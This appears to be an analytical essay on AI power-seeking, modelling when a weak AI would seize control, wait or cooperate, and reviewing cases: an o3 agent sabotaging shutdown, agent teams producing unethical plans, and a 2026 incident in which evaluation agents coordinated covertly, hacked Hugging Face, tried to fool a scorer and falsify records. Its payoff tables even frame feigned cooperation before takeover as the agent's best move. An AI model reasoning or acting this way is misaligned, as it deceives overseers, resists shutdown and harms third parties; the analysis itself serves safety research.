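Bostrom imagines a system that takes over the world to make sure it has produced a single paperclip. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that a 1 percent risk of losing the paperclip would make this plan much less appealing. Suppose the system is already 99.9 percent sure that the paperclip exists, and world domination would make it 99.999 percent sure. If a failed takeover would lose the paperclip, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 99.9 percent. So even a very strong agent may do better to leave things alone if its goal is modest.

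What an agent gains by seizing control can also be worth less than it seems. In Carlsmith's example, someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom may have no use for one they could conquer only with nuclear weapons. A weak AI system that needs allies with other goals must share what they win. Joining a coalition might raise its chance of success from 1 to 20 percent, but if it gets only a twentieth of the gains, the attempt is worth no more to it than trying alone.

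This analysis supports Thorstad's complaint that the argument from power-seeking needs a stronger thesis than its defenders have established. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, Carlsmith concedes that the treatment of instrumental convergence is among the weakest parts of his 2021 report. He still finds it disturbingly plausible that very rapid progress would produce a system that could easily take over.

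One reader of the 2024 essay objected that S will be close to zero, because AI systems will share almost none of our values and won't trust promises to reward them later. The reader also expected such systems to choose plans that look harmless but shift the balance of power in their favour. This is a serious problem for a simple contrast between cooperating and seizing control, because the pi program can do good work for years and use the computing time it earns to prepare to seize control.

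### Waiting and acting early

So far the agent has had one chance to seize power. In practice it can often wait, and how long it waits depends on how its strength will change and how long it expects to exist. Suppose the pi program has a 10 percent chance of seizing a data centre if it tries today, or a 30 percent chance if it tries in any later year. Success is worth 100 and failure 0. Each year of ordinary work is worth 1, and the program gets nothing more if the company replaces it.

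Let q be the chance, in any year, that the agent will still be running a year later. Trying to seize control today is worth 10. Working for a year and then trying is worth 1 + 30q. Cooperating forever is worth 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q).

| Chance of surviving each year | Try today | Try in a year | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 28 | 10 |
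| 99% | 10 | 30.7 | 100 |

If q is below 30 percent, the program does best to try to seize control today, even though it is weak. If q is between 30 and about 97 percent, it should cooperate for a year and then try. If q is higher than that, it should cooperate permanently. People who watched the program only during the first year could not tell the last two cases apart, because it cooperates in both.

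Better treatment narrows the range of q in which the program tries to seize control today and widens the range in which it cooperates for good. If ordinary work is worth 5 a year, the program tries today only if q is below about 17 percent, and it cooperates for good if q is above about 83 percent. But if its later chance of success grows from 30 to 60 percent, q must again be about 92 percent for permanent cooperation to be best. Treatment that keeps a weak agent peaceful may therefore not be enough once the same agent is stronger.

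Tarsney's results also favor waiting when an agent's power is growing. If the agent is certain to be able to try later with prospects at least as good, waiting keeps every option that acting now would give it and may add others. His decision trees include no penalty for delay, so such an agent never has a reason to hurry. An agent that expects to be replaced won't have those later options, so it has no such reason to wait. In Carlsmith's framework, replacement lowers satisfaction, while waiting requires a longer time horizon, since an agent that cares only about this week won't spend years preparing.

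### Trade or seizure

Arguments for lasting cooperation predate most of these models. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals. Hall had suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage, where each side does the work for which it gives up the least.

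Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their model also predicts trade, but only while trade brings in more than force. Waser and Hall are surely right that a weak agent usually needs others. At first, the pi program can get electricity only from people who choose to supply it. Once it controls a power station, that need no longer protects them. An agent that expects to disappear next week gains little from a good reputation, so the argument from trade is weaker for both kinds of agent.

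Matthew Barnett, who comments on AI risk, makes a stronger case for cooperation in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An AI system with an unusual goal, such as acquiring paperclips, could argue for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of them. A violent takeover would use up resources and provoke resistance, including from other AI systems that stood to lose from it. Each additional ally would also make it more likely that someone exposed the plan early.

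Barnett argues that a takeover may not be worthwhile even for an AI system strong enough to carry it out easily, because the gain over compromise may shrink as the takeover gets easier. In the choice rule, S can rise along with p. He also argues that if powerful agents always tried to overthrow those with different values, history would contain far more violent takeovers. He notes that most people have different values from his and have not disempowered him.

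The historical comparison is weaker for an agent that keeps growing. No person can copy himself a thousand times or expect to become far more capable than everyone else combined, so few people have faced the choice Barnett describes on the terms an AI system might. Barnett expects other AI systems to keep such an agent in check, since he doubts that any single system will become strong enough to overthrow existing institutions by surprise. If he is right, p stays low and a growing agent gains little by waiting to seize control later.

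Another reader replied that an AI system might take control without violence. It could spread an ideology that leads people to submit to it, or lobby for laws that let its factories overheat the oceans. Barnett considered the second example violent, but he acknowledged that his argument does not cover a peaceful handover in which people voluntarily give AI systems more and more control. A weak agent may prefer such a path because it loses little if a lawful step fails.

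His argument also depends on the agent having a lawful way to get rich. The pi program can't own anything, and the company can delete it at any time. Saving up for a data centre is not a real alternative for a program that expects to be replaced.

### Legal rights as a way to raise S

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to create that alternative by law. In their starting game, people and a misaligned AI system can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although each would get more if neither did.

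Salib and Goldstein intend these payoffs for systems of moderate power, which have a real chance against people but could also lose. We can adapt the game to a weaker system by assuming its attack succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If people ignore it, it should attack only if p exceeds 3,000/5,000, or 60 percent. If it expects people to attack, ignoring them is worth 0, so even a tiny chance of winning is better. A weak system's choice therefore depends mainly on what it expects people to do. Salib and Goldstein think the owner of a misaligned system has every incentive to replace it, since a better aligned one would be worth more.

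This also explains why they expect legal penalties to fail. A penalty deters by lowering F, but it cannot leave a system much worse off if that system already expects people to delete it. The law has to raise S instead.

A right not to be deleted can make obedience an AI system's best response, but this result is sensitive to the payoffs. In one version, an obedient system gets 1,500 and its owners get 3,500. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, owners could not transfer the 1,000 needed to keep the system obedient and still get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. People also give something up by honouring such a right, so an AI system may doubt that they will keep doing so.

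Salib and Goldstein favour giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then exchange, say, a new vaccine for computing time. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium, because neither side wants to keep trading while the other prepares to strike. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

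The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of trades required. This is true only for a very patient agent. With a discount factor of γ per trade, all future trades together are worth at most 3/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.999 that is 3,000, so no number of trades can reach 5,000. The total can exceed 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994.

Expecting to be replaced has a similar effect. At one trade a day, 1,667 trades take more than four and a half years. A program that expects the company to replace it after one year can expect only 1,095 from trading. Assuming failure is worth nothing, it would attack if its chance of winning 5,000 exceeded about 22 percent. Rights to trade are therefore unlikely to restrain such a program unless it also expects to stay in operation.

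An agent that is growing in power raises a different problem. Salib and Goldstein describe a war between people and an AI system that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that the two sides are equally likely to win. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than that. Suppose instead that the AI system has only a 5 percent chance of winning. It then expects 4 percent from fighting and people expect 76 percent, so it would settle for any share above 4 percent.

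But if people expect its chance of winning to grow to 50 percent, they know it will later demand at least 40 percent and leave them at most 60. They would do better to fight now, when they can expect to get 76 percent. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. A weak AI system that understands this reasoning has a motive to hide its growth or attack first.

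Salib and Goldstein answer that trade avoids the trap because it creates new wealth. By the figures above, trade would have to increase the total by at least 27 percent, since 60 percent of the larger total must be worth more than 76 percent of the original. They also argue that an AI system that is better than people at everything may still trade with them, for example by paying them to maintain its servers, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. But this fails if the resource the AI lacks most is something people need to survive, such as energy. The pi program might reach that point early because its calculations run on electricity.

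Rights could also help an agent become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful system might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needs people. They think rights would at worst delay a conflict that would otherwise happen immediately, though the later conflict could be far more destructive. They expect rights to make little difference either way for systems with little power.

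This last claim depends on how they define low power. They count a system as weak only if people can reliably control it in the long run, however much its interests conflict with their own. A system that needs just a few more resources to become a threat does not count as weak, because it might get them by persuading people, making promises or copying itself. So an empty account and a single slice of a server do not make the pi program weak. If it could talk one of the two employees into copying it to another machine, it would already have moderate power.

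## Whether a weak agent can find a plan that works

An optimal policy follows the best plan by definition. If the pi program were optimal, it would get an employee to copy it to another machine as long as some series of messages would achieve this and sending them would yield more reward than the alternatives. A real program also has to find those messages, much as the office robot has to find the code for the kitchen door.

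Turner said on the AXRP podcast that it would be wrong to say someone has the power to win the lottery, even though the policy of buying the ticket with the right number does win it. The point is clearest for scratch cards, because the winning card is already in the shop and an optimal policy picks it. If the draw takes place after the sale, the result is random in an MDP, and no policy can do better than chance. POWER therefore overstates what an agent can do when the facts it needs are already fixed but it doesn't know them, such as a password or the one argument that would persuade a particular person.

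Daniel Filan, the host, said that an optimal pi program would need computers to store digits but not to calculate them. One of all the possible rules for writing digits happens to produce the correct ones, and an optimal policy simply follows that rule. He raised this as a puzzle because we would expect an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible to need a great many computers. Turner replied that the problem lies partly in formal models that leave out an agent's thinking about its own thinking.

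A real pi program's limited ability therefore gives it more use for a data centre than an optimal program would have, but makes it less likely to find a way to get one.

### When people change their responses

An MDP also makes people easier to outwit than they are in reality. It represents their responses as fixed probabilities, and an optimal policy accounts for them exactly. For example, if one employee never reads the server logs on Fridays, the policy acts on a Friday.

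Suppose each odd request from the pi program carries a 5 percent risk that someone switches it off. The program then survives five requests 77 percent of the time. If the employees grow more suspicious and the risk doubles with each request, the program survives four requests 41 percent of the time and five only 8 percent.

An MDP can still represent the employees' growing suspicion as part of the state. The model no longer fits when the employees change how they respond in a given state, perhaps because they have read about a similar program elsewhere or guessed what the requests are for. A plan that was best against their old behavior may then be among the worst.

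The same is true of POWER in games with several players. The program with two servers had a POWER of 1 against an employee who always checked the same server, but this is little help to a program that can't predict which one she will check.

Turner also doubts that many easy routes to power remain, because power helps with almost any goal and people already compete for it. He would be surprised to find a trick that could make him president in a week. He finds an overlooked trick for improving his research more plausible, because far fewer people are looking for one. This is a good reason to expect that the obvious routes will be closed to a weak agent. The argument is less convincing for routes that only software can take, such as running a thousand copies of itself, because until recently people had little reason to guard against them.

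### The size of the search

Suppose the pi program needs ten steps to get from its text window to a data centre. It can choose among 50 actions at each step, so there are 50¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶, and only one works. A program that checked a million sequences per second would need about 3,100 years to check them all.

Now suppose the program has a list of five subgoals, each two steps after the previous one, with the data centre as the fifth. It can search each two-step stretch separately. Each stretch has 50² = 2,500 possible sequences, so the program checks at most 12,500 in all, which takes about a hundredth of a second.

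| Known subgoals, including the data centre | Steps between them | Sequences to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 5 | 625 million |
| 5 | 2 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 1 | 500 |

A halfway point shortens the search by a factor of more than 150 million. Having more plans that work helps much less. If a million of the original sequences, rather than one, led to the data centre, a program without subgoals would still need about 10¹¹ checks on average.

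Money, passwords and computing time make good subgoals because they are useful for so many things. A program that has learned to do thousands of ordinary tasks has probably learned how to get some of these resources for harmless reasons, so it can already carry out parts of a plan for gaining power. It can also recognise progress without knowing the rest of the plan, since an account with money in it is usually better than an empty one. Chess programs have long used the same method. They can't search from the opening to checkmate, so they look some moves ahead for positions in which they are a piece up, because an extra piece helps in nearly every game. Instrumental convergence therefore makes plans for gaining power easier to find, as well as more often worth following.

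Subgoals can also mislead the program. It may get a password and find that the account it opens doesn't help it reach its goal. And the checks are quick only if the program can run them on a model that predicts the employees well. If it has to try the sequences on the employees, at 20 messages a day, 12,500 attempts of two messages each will take more than three years, and the employees would notice long before then.

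The pi program needs only a plan that works, so the difficulty of finding the best possible plan doesn't rule out a takeover. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* parodies the argument, made by some people, that computational complexity makes an AI takeover impossible because the planning problems are too hard for any machine. In the parody, Hitler could not have conquered the world because setting up supply lines to North America would have required efficient solutions to NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. But generals don't need perfect supply lines.

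### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. It describes an agent, or the process that trains it, as a function that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability that the agent ends up in each of two sets of outcomes, A and B. The function is retargetable from A to B if some permutation of the parameter turns every case in which A is more likely than B into one in which B is more likely than A.

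Their main theorem concerns functions for which n different permutations each turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. The setting must allow the resulting parameters, and no two permutations may produce the same one, even from different starting parameters. Each parameter that favours A then has n counterparts that favour B, which it shares with no other parameter. So in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

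In a small version of Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The ghost has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that picks the best ending survives in four of the six. An agent that always picks the worst ending also survives in four of the six, and one that picks at random survives two times in three. The only agent the theorem doesn't cover is a stubborn one, which walks into the ghost however the values are assigned.

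An agent's chance of finding a plan that works depends on whether it chooses among actions or among their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses deadly traps to collect treasure. Suppose the player starts with five possible actions and dies unless it chooses "down". An agent that picks an action at random then dies four times in five. Most reward functions that directly reward the first action also lead the agent to its death. But when the reward depends on where the agent ends up, most reward functions lead it to choose "down", because it has to stay alive to reach almost anywhere.

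The tendency to seek power also depends on what the agent's goals can score. Turner noted on AXRP that it disappears in deterministic environments if goals can score the agent's whole history of actions and observations in any way, because just as many of these goals favour going left as going right. If goals can score only what the agent observes, the tendency comes back strongly.

### When an agent cannot find the way out

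The video game Montezuma's Revenge was notoriously difficult for learning algorithms because it rarely gives rewards. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, could not train an agent to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for the items an agent holds at the end of the game, and none of these rewards changes whether a DQN agent leaves. An agent that never leaves receives no rewards from outside the room, so those rewards can't change what it learns. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.

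A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Suppose the key in the first room has a higher reward than the sword, so the trained agent stays for the key. If we swap the two rewards, training produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms such as Go-Explore, which can probably explore the whole level, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that this holds generally, since training methods are often impressive because people can use them for many different tasks, and this flexibility also makes them retargetable.

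DQN's failure is a good model of one kind of weakness. An optimal agent would often use the door, but the agent that DQN trains does not. Turner and Tadepalli gave the same reason in 2022 for why training an agent was not yet dangerous. Agents already had an incentive to avoid shutdown, but could not learn action sequences complicated enough to act on it. In the interview, Turner says such plans are not "cognitively accessible" to the agent.

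Partial knowledge may be enough, however. Suppose a far-sighted program in the hub example knows how to reach only k of the nine outcomes beyond the hub and ignores the others. If rewards are independent and uniform, going to the hub is its best choice for k/(k + 1) of goals. This share is zero if the program knows none of the outcomes, one half if it knows one, three quarters if it knows three, and nine tenths if it knows all nine. Most of the tendency to go to the hub therefore appears when the program knows very little about what it could do with a data centre, as long as it knows how to get there.

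### Goals that fit the training

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem still relies on counting permutations of a parameter, although training makes some goals far more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals that are compatible with an agent's training. A reward function is compatible if, in every state the agent visited during training, the action it learned to take has the highest expected reward. They assume that the agent learns a reward function drawn at random from the compatible ones.

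The set of goals that fit an agent's training can be broad even after training succeeds. In the game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behavior in training therefore fits both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

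Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it has never seen. One action is certain to shut it down, and the others lead elsewhere. Rewards are never negative, and the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Some other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them and collect their reward each time.

Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal, and consider a recurrent state that the agent can visit often enough for its discounted number of visits to exceed 1. The reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for this state, or the agent would do better to go there. If we swap the two rewards, going there beats shutting down. The swap changes no rewards in the states from training, so the new goal is as compatible with training as the old one. With n such recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid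 shutdown, which is 90 percent for nine states.

The number of states that count depends on the discount rate γ. A state the agent can stay in counts if it is at most 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

Like the shutdown result for optimal policies, this one holds however few resources the agent has, as long as it has a way to avoid shutdown. But the result also requires that the agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it saw in training. If the pi program can return to answering the same questions as before, the theorem does not apply.

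The random draw is open to the same objection as counting permutations, because training may favour simple goals or goals close to what the designers wanted. Krakovna and Kramar list this random draw among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

Krakovna and Kramar's agent still acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned, even in a situation it has never met, so their theorem allows for training but not for the difficulty of search. Turner and Tadepalli allow for limited search but not for which goals training tends to produce. The pi program got its goal from training and has to search, so neither theorem fully covers it.

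### Rewards and goals

Turner later objected to his own framing of the theorems, which treats reward functions as goals. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the objection in a footnote. A reward changes a network during training and so affects how it will behave in new situations, but capable training methods do not necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward after training.

Suppose the company trained the pi program by rewarding correct decimals. The program might develop a goal of producing decimals, a goal of getting approval from whoever is asking, or just a habit of calculating when a request arrives, since all three would have earned the same reward.

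Turner and colleagues' theorems still hold for optimal policies, but the objection undermines their use in predicting what trained agents will do. Even if nine in ten reward functions favour avoiding shutdown and designers chose among them at random, it would not follow that nine in ten trained agents would avoid shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli's result holds up better, because the reward in it can be just a setting of the training process. If changing that setting redirects the trained agent from one outcome to another, the counting argument applies whatever the agent's goals are. Whether real training responds this way when the outcomes require power is an empirical question. Turner and Tadepalli expect that it will, but they label this as speculation.

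Krakovna and Kramar already allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they assume that the agent learns a goal, and that assumption could fail. In the interview, Turner asked what the best case against power-seeking would be. He imagined agents that learn a strong drive to cooperate from tasks they do together, or that respond to the world like a very sophisticated thermostat. A thermostat keeps a room near the set temperature but doesn't act to prevent people from turning down the heating.

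The objection therefore mainly concerns how likely training is to produce something like the pi program. A data centre is just as useful to a program that has that goal and plans for it, however the goal arose.

### How long a task present models can complete

Whether a program could carry out such a plan depends partly on how well it handles long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The researchers time people on each task, fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, and find where it crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. On tasks they can do, models are usually several times faster than people.

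In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, reached about 4 hours and 49 minutes. By May, METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still rising fast and are becoming harder to measure. Their update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article gives the doubling time in METR's earlier plot as four months. At that pace, horizons would grow from 16 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, in a little over a year. METR's original extrapolation assumed a doubling every six to seven months and put the 167-hour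 mark in 2030.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours.

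A 50 percent success rate is also low for an agent whose plan fails if it makes one mistake. Suppose the pi program has to complete five tasks in a row, with one attempt at each. If all five are at its 50 percent horizon, it completes all five 3 percent of the time. That rises to 33 percent if the tasks are easy enough for it to succeed at each one 80 percent of the time, and to 95 percent if it succeeds at each one 99 percent of the time. METR considers it impossible to estimate a 99 percent horizon without much larger and better sets of tasks, including about 300 highly varied ones for each range of lengths.

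Repeated attempts help less than these figures might suggest. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plan made of five such tasks picked at random would probably include at least one that the model always fails, so even with unlimited attempts it could complete only about 13 percent of such plans. A person or another program that could do the tasks it always fails would help it more than any number of attempts.

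### What the time horizons leave out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. In January 2026, METR noted that none of them involved a back-and-forth with a person. Long human projects usually do, so it is unclear what a time horizon of several years would mean. Results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could win someone's trust over several weeks or adjust when that person became suspicious.

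Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. With a horizon that short, the office delivery robot could not get very far with a plan.

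Judgement is harder to measure and seems to lag behind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program looking for a way to gain power would often face similar problems, where no automatic check could confirm that it was making progress.

Everyday work may be harder for models than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measurements with data on how models perform inside AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on extrapolated task lengths, but we should expect a gap in this direction because real projects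 are messier than test tasks.

How reassuring this is depends on the route. If the pi program has to win over two employees, it needs abilities that METR's tasks barely test, and the employees can change their minds at any time. If it can escape through a flaw in the server's software, it needs the kind of skill current models are best at, and it can check for itself whether each step has worked.

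## What present AI agents with limited access do

Language models now work as agents. A program gives them a task and uses their output to run commands, search the web or send messages. Researchers use such agents to test whether the behaviour described in the theorems appears in practice. How much a test shows depends on what the agent could access at the start and whether its instructions pushed it towards the behaviour.

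### Making money and finishing the task

Yufei He and colleagues built a set of test scenarios for instrumental goals in a 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They suspected that training a model directly for results would make it pursue unrequested intermediate goals more often than training it on people's judgements of its answers. In one case, a model given the task of making money also pursued copying itself, which the prompt had not asked it to do. Omohundro and Bostrom describe this pattern. Such a scenario shows which steps a model chooses, but it is weaker evidence that the model could carry them out on a guarded machine.

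In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether an AI agent would resist being shut down. The agent could run commands on a test computer and had to solve simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was also instructed to allow itself to be shut down.

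Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the model had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told models that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later reported that some models interfered even when explicitly told not to.

The critics are probably right that o3 was mostly trying to finish its task. But the argument that agents will protect themselves assumes no other motive, since a robot that disables its off switch in order to fetch coffee is also trying to finish its task. The critics' experiment shows that a sentence in the prompt can change which option the model prefers. In both versions of the experiment, the agent gained at most a few more minutes of work.

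### Teams with narrow jobs

A company may also give a task to several agents at once. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents played a consulting firm. They could email one another and search the web, and their only product was a written proposal. In the other two, they wrote software in a shared set of files.

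In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The consulting tasks came from real cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. One software task was to choose, from a collection of news articles, the 50 that would attract the most views. False stories in the collection tended to attract more views than true ones. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the agents roles and a business goal but did not tell them to ignore ethics.

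The teams of agents did better on business and worse on ethics than the single agents. In a consumer loan task, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. It refused to target the most profitable customers because it identified this as predatory lending. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics with a plan that picked out people in poor areas and refinanced their loans automatically.

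Part of the difference comes from refusals, which score perfectly on ethics and badly on business. On the original scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points. Human raters, who read 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them, also found the teams' work less ethical.

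The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents that only had to search the web or project revenue rarely considered how the whole plan would affect customers. When some agents objected, the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. As a result, the team that produced the final proposal was more compliant than the original team.

The result depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Teams of OpenAI's models showed no such difference in most scenarios.

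None of these agents gained money, access or permissions, so this is not a test of power-seeking. The harm came from a narrow objective, which makes it more like the harm caused by the assistant that blocked a hallway while helping someone else. It also means that we can't infer how a team will behave from testing its members one at a time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation formed a team that nobody had planned. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in parallel, and some ran for days. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000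 messages and files.

OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but they could all install software packages from an internal store. The store did not keep its users apart, so agents could see traces of others at work and found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual filters against hacking.

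The agents' reach grew in stages.

| Date in July | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|
| 8 | A shared message board |
| 9 | More flexible internet access, through another organisation's rented computing environment |
| 10 | Working Hugging Face credentials that they found exposed online |
| 11 | The ability to read files and then run programs on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Private database records and code |

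Most of these steps were close to what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call free or cheap lunches. An agent can use a password without using it up, and can share it with hundreds of others by posting it on the board. The attack began to fade early on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following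 days looking for a way to fool the scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and stealing answers was a much smaller motive.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An optimal policy would have done that. Here, a lack of knowledge made the agents more dangerous, because their search for a plan went wrong and took them through another company's servers.

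### What the agents could do together

METR credits the group with several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a long run. A simple calculation shows why communication helps so much. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making each one. A single agent has a one in a million chance of making all three. If 700 agents work without any contact, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is 0.07 percent. If they share every discovery, the group has a 99.7 percent chance of getting all three.

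The calculation treats the agents' chances as independent. Copies of one model tend to get stuck at the same points, so real groups gain less than it predicts. Even so, when agents can talk to each other, the limits on each one don't reliably indicate what the group can do.

The group could also run experiments that made no sense for an individual agent. Some tests on the grading process were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them, while the others learned from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. They also pressed agents whose runs already seemed spoiled, arguing that these agents had no score to lose. By the choice rule, such agents should take the risk, like the pi program on the night the company will wipe it.

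Other agents applied the same rule and held back. One had prepared a risky experiment but estimated that it would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and spoil the agent's own result in more than 10 percent, perhaps 20. The agent removed the experiment a few minutes before finishing its task.

The agents often coordinated poorly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. Another impersonated a colleague by accident. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the joint work helped and how much was a distraction.

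The account itself also has limitations. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive, or their motives more innocent, than they were. This is less likely to have affected the main numbers than the descriptions of what the agents intended.

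### Was it a drive for power?

The agents took credentials, internet access and control of computers from organisations that had not agreed to it. These are all resources, but the agents' reasoning, as METR describes it, kept returning to the score. One of the main organisers among the agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own task. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no such connection, but its run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

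Several agents damaged or ended their own runs for the group's benefit. This is hard to reconcile with a goal of individual survival, but it fits a goal that other copies can continue to pursue. The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of this. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

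Instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive, however. A program that breaks into a company's servers to improve a test score fits Bostrom's thesis well. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is real evidence for Goal Pursuit among present agents but very weak evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents' aims didn't require them to take control away from people in general, and METR did not examine whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

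The agents' motives for joining are perhaps more worrying. Of 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack and still active during it, more than 90 percent took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

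One researcher noted that these agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may have led them to treat messages on the board as instructions. Turner's best case against power-seeking relied partly on a learned drive to cooperate, but here a similar inclination may have helped spread the attack, because the agents cooperated with each other and not with the people whose systems they were using.

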